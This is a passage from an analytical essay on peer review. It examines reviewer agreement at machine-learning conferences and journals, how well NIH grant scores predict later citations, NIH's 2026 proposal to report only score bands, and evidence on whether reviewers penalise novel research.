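The subjective share may also be larger than 50%. Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels out much of their individual opinion, so Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between the two committees' average scores. The observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their estimate, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29 between single reviewers, which would make the subjective share about 70%. Huang's equivalent figure for single reviewers in 2021 is 0.26 or 0.32, depending on whether committees had four reviewers or three. One possible explanation for the gap between prediction and observation is that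 reviewers on the same committee read one another's comments and move their scores closer together. The model includes this agreement in its estimate of shared quality, although it disappears when a different committee reads the paper.

Cortes and Lawrence do not think that conferences should remove all of this variation. In a later talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence argued that "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If every committee made the same mistake, a certain kind of paper would never get published, whereas a paper that one committee wrongly rejected can succeed at the next. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. Lawrence's is a good argument against forcing reviewers to agree, but resubmission takes up reviewers' time, and a wrong rejection hurts most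 when a researcher has only a few papers to show an employer.

### Journals

Journals rarely send a paper to two full committees, so most studies of journals compare individual reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 such studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, similar to the figures for grant proposals. Giving large studies more weight lowered the average to 0.23.

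The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Larger studies found less agreement, with an expected reliability of about 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 in a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to be published only when they find high agreement. Studies that did not describe their rating scale, a sign of poor quality, also reported more agreement. Academic field made no detectable difference. Neither did hiding authors' names from reviewers, although only three of the 44 results in that analysis came from journals known to hide them.

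Some of the journal studies used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average was 0.17. For the 2021 NeurIPS decisions, kappa is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or 0.34. The journal figure compares individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure compares committees that each combined several reviews and a discussion, so the higher kappa does not mean that NeurIPS reviewers are twice as good.

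*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that kappa understates agreement, and reports substantial agreement at a German medical journal using a different statistic. Reviewers there agreed about acceptance but not rejection. This is the reverse of the pattern at ESA, so reviewers may not agree on clear rejections at every venue.

Journals have also reviewed the same paper twice without knowing it. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an older test in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Nine went through review unrecognised, and eight of those were rejected, mostly for serious flaws in method. This result is less damning than it looks, because a journal that rejects 80% of submissions would turn down about seven of nine if it decided at random.

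### Conferences since 2021

Huang (October 2026) treats the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements at a machine-learning conference. Two large conferences ran randomised experiments in 2026, described in NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment* and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), but these tested reviewers' use of AI, not whether a second committee would accept the same papers.

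Researchers have instead simulated second committees from the public ratings of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang used final scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over those years. The method may understate disagreement, since with four reviewers per paper it gave 21.9% for 2021, when the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision.

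*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the ratings reviewers gave before discussion to estimate how many accepted papers a second set of reviewers would also accept. If ICLR accepted the top 32% of papers by average rating, that share would have been 56% in 2023 but only 47% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in late 2026. Random selection would give 32%. The number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458 over the same period.

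Reviewers' ratings of the same paper were slightly closer together in 2025 than in 2023, so reviewers had not become more erratic by then. But the estimated variance between papers had fallen by a third as fewer papers got clearly high ratings, which is range restriction again, now across a whole conference. The sharper fall in 2027 came mostly from changes in procedure. ICLR cut its rating scale from six levels to four, and papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four.

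The two ICLR studies are compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores. Reviewers on the same committee agree much more after discussion, but they may not agree any more with a second committee. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

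## Do higher scores go to better research?

Research that reviewers score well tends to be cited more later, but the tendency is weak. Across thousands of NIH grants, the difference in average citations is clear, yet the scores are little help in predicting which of two good proposals will turn out better. Agreement between reviewers does not show whether their scores are valid measures of research quality.

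### The trend across 137,215 grants

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews several studies that compare reviewers' scores with later results. The largest is by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), who followed 137,215 NIH research grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. They compared these counts with the application's percentile, where 0 is best and 100 is worst.

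Li and Agha left out rejected applications. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded researchers would probably publish more than unfunded ones even if NIH picked the winners at random. Comparing funded projects only with each other makes it easier to attribute a link between scores and results to the panel's judgment.

A percentile 10 points worse (about one standard deviation) went with 19% fewer citations and 15% fewer papers. Some of that gap could come from reviewers favouring prominent applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's past papers, citations, grants, training, institution and demographics. The gap shrank but did not disappear:

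| Outcome | Change for a percentile 10 points worse, after adjustments |
|---|---|
| Citations | −15% |
| Papers | −7% |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% of their year | −16% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | −19% |
| Papers among the most-cited 0.1% | −22% |
| Patents | −14% |

The panels apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. Adjustments cannot capture everything about an applicant's reputation, but scores predicted citations about as well for applicants who had never held an NIH grant as for those who had. The applicants without a previous grant presumably had less of a reputation to influence the panels.

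Scores were most informative among the best-rated grants. Li and Agha found that among grants at the 15th percentile or better, each percentile point worse was associated with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% over the whole range. Clancy notes that a top-scoring grant was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a paper in the most-cited 0.1%. He doesn't find this impressive, since a very accurate panel might have produced a tenfold difference. Scores did not predict how many of a grant's papers would be among the least-cited 20%.

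### Two proposals near the funding line

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH institutes seldom fund applications with worse percentiles and some had recently stopped funding near the 10th percentile.

They also found that each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer papers, but scores explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity. If one grant were picked at random from the more productive half and one from the less productive half, the more productive grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

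The two analyses roughly agree about the trend, although they sound contradictory. The average grant in the full data received 291 citations, so 9.6 citations per percentile point is about 3% of the average, close to Li and Agha's 2.9% for the best-scored grants. But citations vary enormously between individual grants. The standard deviation in the full data was 574, and half of the grants received 116 or fewer. A 10-point difference in percentile corresponds to about 96 citations on average, while two grants with the same percentile can easily differ by several hundred.

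The trend therefore matters more for comparing large groups of grants than for choosing between two applications with close scores. NIH funds thousands of grants, and at face value a group scored around the 5th percentile would get about a third more citations than a group scored around the 15th. But when an applicant at the 12th percentile loses to one at the 11th, the scores are almost no evidence that the winner had the better project.

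Fang and colleagues go further and argue that grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles are indistinguishable. In their data, only grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly stood out. Part of their evidence is that neighbouring percentiles did not differ significantly, which is a weak test. With about 5,000 grants per percentile point and a standard deviation near 574 citations, each comparison would have a standard error of about 12 citations, so most would be insignificant even if the trend of 9.6 citations per point continued to the 20th percentile. The trend may well flatten, though, since Li and Agha found that between the 20th and 30th percentiles, scores predicted almost no difference in the number of top 0.1% papers.

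Clancy suspects the disagreement comes from the choice between modelling raw citation counts and modelling proportional differences. Clancy prefers proportional differences because a few grants collect so many citations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Agha also found a clear trend in raw counts, of about four citations per point after their adjustments.

Fang and colleagues also point out that the trend could be partly spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition for grants increased, so newer grants tended to have both better percentiles and more citations. This is a good reason to distrust the unadjusted figure of 9.6, but it doesn't explain Li and Agha's result, since they compared grants from the same year. The trend could also arise if NIH cut the budgets of grants with poor scores, but adjusting for award size made no difference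 to Li and Agha's estimate.

Two earlier studies, each of a single NIH institute, found no relationship. One covered just over 400 renewed grants at the institute for general medical sciences, and could easily have missed a correlation of 0.09, roughly what Fang and colleagues' figures imply. The other covered 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute, which should usually be enough to detect a correlation of that size, so the trend may not hold in every part of NIH.

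None of these studies can show what the rejected proposals would have produced. The 2009 US stimulus bill allowed a partial test, because NIH spent $1.7 billion of the stimulus money on projects it would normally have rejected. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), as described by Clancy, found that normally funded projects produced 13% more papers than stimulus projects. The most-cited paper from a stimulus project had 7% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a normally funded one. A normally funded project had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% for a stimulus project.

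These differences are modest, considering that the normally funded group included all of NIH's top-rated proposals as well as those that narrowly succeeded. But NIH presumably spent the extra money on the better rejected proposals, so the comparison does not show how the bottom half of proposals would have turned out if funded. Panels may be much better at recognising those.

### Scores and citations for papers

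Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations that year's submissions had received. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the result.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average quality score and citations was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

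Part of the difference is due to range restriction: the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter of submissions, so their scores varied less. If scores follow a bell curve and an extra point means the same everywhere on the scale, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.15. Scores were probably less informative among the accepted papers, but the data barely rule out that they were equally informative throughout.

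NeurIPS also asked reviewers whether each paper could have a major impact. For accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. The two committees' confidence ratings for the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, so confidence seems to reflect something about the paper, though it may not be clarity. Popular topics could have both more reviewers who know the area well and more researchers to cite the papers.

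Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals published 62 of them, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. The journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited of these papers.

Chance could easily explain why the three journals published none of the 14 most-cited papers. They published 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared, or 7.6%. If they had picked those 62 at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. The result shows that the journals were not very good at spotting the papers that would be cited most. But 14 papers are too few to support the suggestion by Siler's team that the journals were biased against exceptional work.

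It also reveals little about peer review, because editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them to reviewers. Bloom (2014), the *BMJ*'s executive editor, points this out in *Peer review and gatekeeping*. Reviewers check whether the authors did the work properly and whether the data support the conclusions, while editors choose what will interest their readers. Bloom concedes that editors often ask reviewers about interest too, which blurs the distinction.

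According to Clancy, Siler's team found that among 89 manuscripts the journals rejected after review, those with more favorable reviews went on to get slightly more citations. The relationship among 40 accepted manuscripts was also positive, but too weak to distinguish from noise.

The link between scores and quality is clearer in larger samples. *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna 2017) studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Because economists commonly post drafts before publication, Card and DellaVigna could count citations for both accepted and rejected papers. Clancy reports that papers with better recommendations were more likely to be among the most-cited 2% in the journal. Among rejected papers alone, those with better reviews also tended to get more citations.

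By contrast, Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant relationship for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s, though a sample that size would probably miss any correlation much below 0.15. They also read the reviews, none of which discussed how many citations a paper might get. Only about 20% of the positive comments and 6% of the negative ones were about the choice of topic. Most were general impressions or comments on the argument, so these reviewers were apparently not trying to predict influence.

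### Are citations a fair test?

Acceptance can itself raise citations, because a famous journal or conference gives a paper more readers. Comparing the citations of accepted and rejected papers can therefore make peer review look better than it is. Comparing scores with citations within each group avoids most of this problem but narrows the range of quality, as at NeurIPS.

Another way to control for a journal's prestige is to compare papers published in the same journal. A study of ecology journals, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, examined manuscripts that one journal had rejected and another had later published. On average, they received only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. This is good evidence that rejections help predict a paper's later influence, although the decisions combined the views of editors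 and reviewers.

Citations may also not measure what editors and reviewers look for. Bloom notes that the *BMJ*'s research editors look for papers that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership, and do not try to predict citations. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about NeurIPS, where the quality score covered rigour and clarity as well as significance. If a reviewer correctly gave a high score to a careful proof on an unfashionable topic, and the paper was rarely cited, a test based on citations would count the score as a mistake.

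A weak correlation between panel scores and citations can understate how well panels judge research, because citations are also an imperfect measure of its value. Suppose that scores and citations each have a correlation of 0.3 with the true value of research, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between them would then be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, about the same as among the best-scored NIH grants.

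Citations could also make scores look more valid than they are, because reviewers and citing authors may share an enthusiasm for a fashionable method or a famous laboratory. Li and Agha's adjustments partly account for a laboratory's fame but not for a method's popularity. Clancy doubts that noise in citations fully explains their weak relationship with peer review scores, since other measures, such as the confidence ratings at NeurIPS, are more strongly related to citations.

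### NIH's proposal to withhold scores

In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop telling anyone an application's final score or percentile. A working group of NIH leaders had reviewed research on whether scores predict results, and described them as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". Panel members would vote as before and NIH would still calculate the score, but it would report only one of three bands:

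- "most competitive", for the top 25%
- "competitive", for the next 25%
- "not discussed", for the rest

NIH would withhold the numbers from applicants, its own programme staff, the leaders of its institutes, and the advisory councils that carry out a second stage of review.

The proposal continues a change in how NIH makes awards. Until January 2026, many institutes used paylines, percentile cut-offs within which they funded nearly every application, according to Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* (2025). NIH now wants staff to consider the whole peer review alongside health priorities, the research workforce and the balance of the portfolio, and thinks a single number gets too much attention. In *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), NIH says it made the bands wide to keep them from acting as new paylines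 and to have staff consider more applications. NIH adds that the National Science Foundation and two other federal funders already report reviews in a similar way.

NIH is right that scores can't separate close competitors, but the top band would cover 25 percentile points, including the range in which Li and Agha found scores most informative. Their estimate for the best-scored grants implies that a grant at the 15th percentile would get about 35% fewer citations than one at 0. Even Fang and colleagues found that the top few percentiles stood out, and programme staff would no longer know which applications were in them.

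The proposal would also keep the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria, which are among the less reliable numbers, but not the average of the whole panel's votes. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) objects that this average, the final score, is the only result that captures every member's vote after discussion. It accepts that scores are imperfect but replies that "imperfect information is far more useful than none".

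Officials would have a lot of choice within the top band. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, puts the success rate at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20% in recent years. If every award went to an application in the top 25%, officials would have to turn down about half the applications in that band without knowing how the panel had ranked them.

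The Society for Neuroscience (2026) argues that peer review would become more of an "eligibility screen", with the choice among passing applications based on administrative priorities. It concedes that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but says they can still show an important difference between the top and bottom of a group. It also warns that applicants, Congress and the public would find it harder to tell when NIH had departed from the reviewers' judgment. This seems to be the strongest objection, because hiding the score removes a number others could use to check NIH's choices without making those choices more accurate.

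A little evidence favours official discretion. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH must have funded most of them as exceptions. These grants received more citations than their scores would predict. But staff made such exceptions rarely, with the scores in front of them, and presumably for strong reasons. They might not do as well if they routinely had to choose half of a band without scores.

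The critics mostly suggest adding information. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, wants NIH to report scores and percentiles alongside the bands and to keep an auditable record. The Open Research Funders Group, in *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, recommends publishing the uncertainty around each score and experimenting with drawing lots, and asks NIH to release the evidence behind the proposal. Reporting uncertainty would fit the research better than the bands do, because staff could see both when two applications are too close to separate and when they are far apart.

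Fang and colleagues suggested something closer to NIH's plan in 2016. Reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications, and NIH could then choose among those at random or by programme priorities. Officials would have no discretion under a random draw, but nearly complete discretion if they chose by programme priorities.

DrugMonkey suspects that awards in fiscal 2026 already worked much as NIH proposes, because many applications with single-digit percentiles seemed to go unfunded. The evidence is one reviewer's recollection of one panel, and the low success rate could explain the unfunded applications even if staff had not changed how they choose. The comment period on the proposal closed on October 13, 2026. The Open Research Funders Group still described the change as a proposal in early November, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since.

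## Do reviewers penalise novel research?

Journals don't seem to penalise finished papers for novelty, at least as researchers usually measure it. Grant reviewers may mark down very novel proposals, but the main experiment on this isn't conclusive. Even a clear penalty wouldn't prove bias, because unusual ideas often fail and reviewers may be right to be wary of them.

### How researchers measure novelty

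Most studies count a paper or proposal as novel if it combines existing knowledge in an unusual way. A computer can check this for thousands of papers, so researchers don't have to rely on experts who might share the bias being studied.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, measured a grant proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. They hired a librarian to label 150 proposals with the standard subject terms that librarians assign to medical papers. Each proposal got about 12 terms, which make 66 pairs.

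Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked at reference lists instead. They took every pair of journals that a paper cited and checked whether any earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. Each new pair added to the paper's score, and it added more if the two journals had little in common:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is high when other papers cite the two journals alongside the same other journals. One example is a 2004 paper that introduced an automated way to slice and image brain tissue inside an electron microscope. It cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs, nine of them new. All nine joined *Nature Materials* to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The paper scored 5.79, which put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty. Most papers score zero, including the 89% of those published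 in 2001 that contained no new pair.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, asked how rare a pair of journals was, not whether it was new. They compared the number of papers that cited both journals with the number expected if citations were shuffled at random:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If 20 papers cited both journals, and shuffling would give 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, then z is −3 and the pair is unusual. A paper's novelty depends on the most unusual tenth of its pairs, and its "conventionality" on the median pair. A paper can therefore score high on both if most of its pairs are common and a few are unusual.

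All these measures miss a surprising result from a standard experiment, or a new argument against an accepted theory if it cites the same literature as everyone else. They can also count a trivial reference to a distant field as novelty. To reduce that problem, Wang and colleagues ignored the least-cited half of journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. The reuse requirement also excludes ideas that nobody took up, which could make novel work look more successful than it is. However, the main results held when they relaxed these rules. About 96% of the new pairs crossed disciplines, so a penalty on this kind of novelty would be hard to distinguish from a penalty on interdisciplinary work.

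### A competition for medical research ideas

Boudreau and colleagues worked with a medical school running a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of its researchers, who each scored 15 short proposals for likely impact, from 1 (lowest) to 10. The organisers assigned the proposals at random and hid the applicants' names, and reviewers did not see one another's scores.

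Very novel proposals got lower scores than otherwise similar ones. After adjustments for topic, format and the applicant's record, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose slightly with novelty, so reviewers apparently preferred moderate novelty.

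The organisers randomised who read each proposal but could not randomise how novel it was, so the random assignment supports this result less than it seems to. Without the adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points and indistinguishable from zero. Novel proposals therefore did about as well as the rest in the actual competition.

Whether there was a penalty therefore depends on the adjustments. The researchers had the data needed to make them for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. They adjusted for individual subject terms as well as for length, references, figures and publications. Together these explained almost as much of the variation in scores as each proposal's own average would have. Boudreau and colleagues find this reassuring, because it leaves little variation that a factor they overlooked could explain. But it also leaves little variation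 from which to estimate the effect of novelty, and a handful of odd proposals could have produced much of the estimated effect.

Li and Agha found that NIH grants with better review scores tended to produce more very highly cited papers. This gives some reason to doubt that reviewers heavily penalise work that turns out to be important. But the study covered only funded grants, so panels could have rejected many novel proposals without affecting the result.

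### Citations to novel papers

Wang and colleagues followed about 660,000 papers for 15 years after their publication in 2001. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field. They compared these papers with those that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and number of references.

Highly novel papers received 16% more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. Compared with papers with no new pairs, their odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field were 57% higher, their odds of being among the most-cited 10% were 18% higher, and their odds of being among the least-cited 10% were 15% higher.

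Recognition also came late. When the researchers counted only the first two years of citations, highly novel papers had about 25% lower odds of being in the top 1%. From the fourth year on, their odds were higher, and the gap kept growing. The brain-imaging paper from 2004 did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012. Testing reviewers against two or three years of citations will therefore tend to favour those who marked down the novel work.

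Highly novel papers had most of their later success outside their own field. They were no more likely than other papers to be in the top 1% by citations from their own field, but their odds of being in the top 1% by citations from other fields were 95% higher. This is a problem for peer review because editors and funders usually look for reviewers in the paper's own field.

Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with a 17% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. They infer that leading journals make novel work harder to publish. This evidence is weaker than the citation results. Before adjustments, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors, although adjusting for the length of the reference list is reasonable because a long list offers more chances for a new pair. The researchers also saw only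 where each paper was published, so they could not tell whether a better journal had rejected it or its authors had preferred a specialist one.

Novel papers may also take longer to get through review. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) discusses a study of about 700,000 publications by Liang, Mao and Li, which found that more novel papers had longer handling times. Such delays can reflect resistance from reviewers or reasonable requests for more evidence.

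### Manuscripts at 49 journals

Researchers need records of rejected manuscripts to find out whether journals turn novel work away. Stories of famous rejections, such as *Nature*'s refusal of Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, cannot settle the question because people remember the mistakes but not the novel papers that journals accepted. Teplitskiy and colleagues obtained records of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physical science journals.

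The journals accepted novel manuscripts more often. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. The overall rate was 32%.

Editors were mainly responsible for this preference. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers' recommendations had no clear relationship with novelty overall, though reviewers for the physical science journals slightly favoured it. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel 7 points more often than the least novel. At *Cell* this difference was 18 points. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers did not penalise novelty much, but weak evidence that they rewarded it.

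Conventionality mattered more. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate almost 20 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* went against this pattern. Manuscripts that cited an unusually wide range of journals for the length of their reference lists also did worse. Journals seem to favour an unusual combination in an otherwise conventional paper.

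The main weakness is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually needed a published version to calculate a manuscript's novelty, and they could not trace about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected. For the physical science journals, they could analyse only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If novel manuscripts are harder to publish anywhere after a rejection, more of them will be missing, and journals will seem more favourable to novelty than they are. The researchers found the same pattern among *Cell* manuscripts whose original versions they had, but this sample also included only manuscripts they had matched to published papers.

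Wang's result on journals may conflict less with Teplitskiy's than it seems to. Wang and colleagues examined the most novel 1% of papers, based on pairs of journals that had never been cited together before, while Teplitskiy and colleagues compared fifths, based on pairs that were only rare. Journals could welcome moderately unusual work and still resist the most unusual. But Teplitskiy's study is better evidence on whether reviewers and editors discriminate against novel work, because it includes rejected manuscripts.

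### Why proposals and papers may get different treatment

Teplitskiy and colleagues find a plausible explanation in a model by Gross and Bergstrom. Suppose that reviewers value results that change their minds, and that they give an unexpected hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. A proposal to test it contains no results, so their estimate stays at 10% and they think the project will probably fail. If the applicants do the work anyway and submit strong data to a journal, the same reviewers might raise their estimate to 90% and be impressed because they had doubted the idea. They could therefore reject the proposal and accept the paper without being biased in either decision.

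Journals also receive a favourable selection of novel projects, because teams whose unusual ideas failed often have nothing to submit. Grant panels have to judge all such ideas before anyone knows which will work. The favourable reception of novel manuscripts is therefore weak evidence of how panels treat novel proposals. Rejection also does more damage at the proposal stage. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, but Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals and the research behind them.

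### Where a penalty could come from

Critical readers can find more to object to in a novel proposal because nobody has yet shown that its approach works. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that reviewers also misjudge very new ideas because they interpret them through what they already know. They found that expertise makes reviewers harsher. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this difference must come from the reviewers rather than the proposals. The researchers think that most readers can see a proposal's merits, but only specialists see many of its problems. However, specialists were no harsher on novel proposals than on others, so their harshness alone cannot explain a novelty penalty.

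Reviewers may also be swayed more by other reviewers' low scores than by their high ones. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two real grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 projects. After reviewers had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them scores attributed to other reviewers and varied whether these were higher or lower. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In their explanations, those who had seen lower scores focused more on finding weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to mention confidence in their own judgment.

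This is causal evidence that sharing scores can lower them. The effect applies to any proposal on which reviewers disagree, so it would penalise novelty only if reviewers disagree more about novel proposals.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found no such imbalance when scientists weighed other people's scores. They asked 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants to rank projects for funding, using real abstracts and invented panel scores. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped. The two results are compatible, since revising one's own opinion is a different task from combining other people's. The participants also had no money at stake and may have been more even-handed than a real panel.

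One critical reviewer can have a lot of power even when reviewers treat good and bad scores alike. Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries in which a single negative review cut an otherwise highly rated proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to 25%. If only proposals with near-perfect averages win, one low score is enough to rule a proposal out, because the other reviewers can't score it high enough to compensate.

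The evidence so far doesn't show that reviewers disagree more about novel work. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no more disagreement over novel manuscripts. This weakens a common criticism of averaging scores, and of the near-unanimity that selective funders require. Many critics say these favour proposals that nobody dislikes, but that would put novel work at a disadvantage only if reviewers disagreed more about it. More worryingly, Boudreau's team concludes that reviewers may not notice when a novel project has an unusual chance of a very large success. If they had noticed, some should have given such projects very high scores.

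### Two proposals with the same expected value

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two proposals. The safe one will certainly produce 10 units of value. The risky one has a 10% chance of producing 100 units and will otherwise produce nothing, so its expected value is also 10. Five reviewers estimate each proposal's value and then score it from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

| | Safe proposal | Risky proposal |
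|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' estimates of expected value | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 40 |
| Average estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Scores | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 |
| Average score | 7 | 4.4 |
| Funded under averaging? | Yes | No |
| Funded if one enthusiast can decide? | No | Yes |

Averaging the estimates would correctly produce a tie. The risky proposal loses because the scale stops at 10. The enthusiast thinks the risky proposal is worth four times as much as the safe one but can give it only three more points. Reviewers who score the most likely outcome instead of the expected value would add to the problem, since the risky project will probably fail.

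Some foundations have tried letting a single reviewer guarantee a proposal funding even if the others object. Carson and colleagues call this a "golden ticket" and mention a similar suggestion to give NIH programme staff this power. In the example, a golden ticket gets the risky project funded, but the funder gains nothing on average because both projects have an expected value of 10.

The funder does take on more risk. If it makes ten such choices and backs the risky project every time, it has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of getting no successes, which could alarm a small charity. A large agency with 1,000 independent projects of this kind would expect about 100 successes and rarely get fewer than 80, so it has little reason to avoid risk for its own sake.

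A golden ticket raises the expected value only if the enthusiastic reviewer has some ability to tell which proposals will succeed. Suppose that 10% of risky proposals would succeed, and that each reviewer independently loves 40% of the future successes and 20% of the future failures. One reviewer's enthusiasm, taken alone, then makes success more likely, but a proposal that exactly one of five reviewers loves has only a 6.6% chance of success, because the indifference of the other four counts against it. Now suppose each reviewer loves only 10% of the future successes and 5% of the future failures. Enthusiasm is still twice as common for successes, but a proposal with exactly one enthusiast now has a 15% chance, because the indifference of the other four is much weaker evidence of failure.

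A funder should therefore make tickets scarce, for example by giving each reviewer one per funding round. Lane's results suggest that reviewers should also use them before seeing anyone else's scores, because an enthusiastic reviewer may back down after seeing them.

A milder option is to give some credit for disagreement among reviewers. The scientists in Carson's experiment did this, accepting an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores was 1 higher. This preference was small compared with their preference for high averages, but stronger for projects close to their own expertise. Applying the whole group's preferences to several sets of review scores would have changed about 5% of funding decisions, and applying the preferences of those with closer expertise would have changed about 10%.

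In a separate experiment with 250 scientists, those who had to cut one project from their list tended to drop one that reviewers disagreed on. Extra money did not lead scientists to add such projects. If real panels act the same way, they will become more cautious as success rates fall.

### Caution or bias?

Reviewers may be right to score novel proposals lower, because such proposals may be worth less on average. Most unusual ideas fail, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for very novel proposals.

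Wang found that highly novel papers get 16% more citations on average, but this doesn't settle whether reviewers penalise novel research, because the data cover only projects that led to a published paper. Novel projects that produced nothing are missing, so novel proposals could be worse than conventional ones on average even though novel papers are cited more.

To tell whether reviewers are biased against novel research or just cautious about its risks, a funder would need to compare novel and conventional proposals that had received the same score. If the novel ones produced more value on average, counting every failure as zero, reviewers had underrated them. If the two groups did equally well, the lower scores given to novel work were justified. The funder would also have to support some proposals that reviewers disliked, and could choose some of these by lottery. The comparison should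 run for at least ten years and count influence in other fields, since novel work tends to gain influence late and outside its own field.

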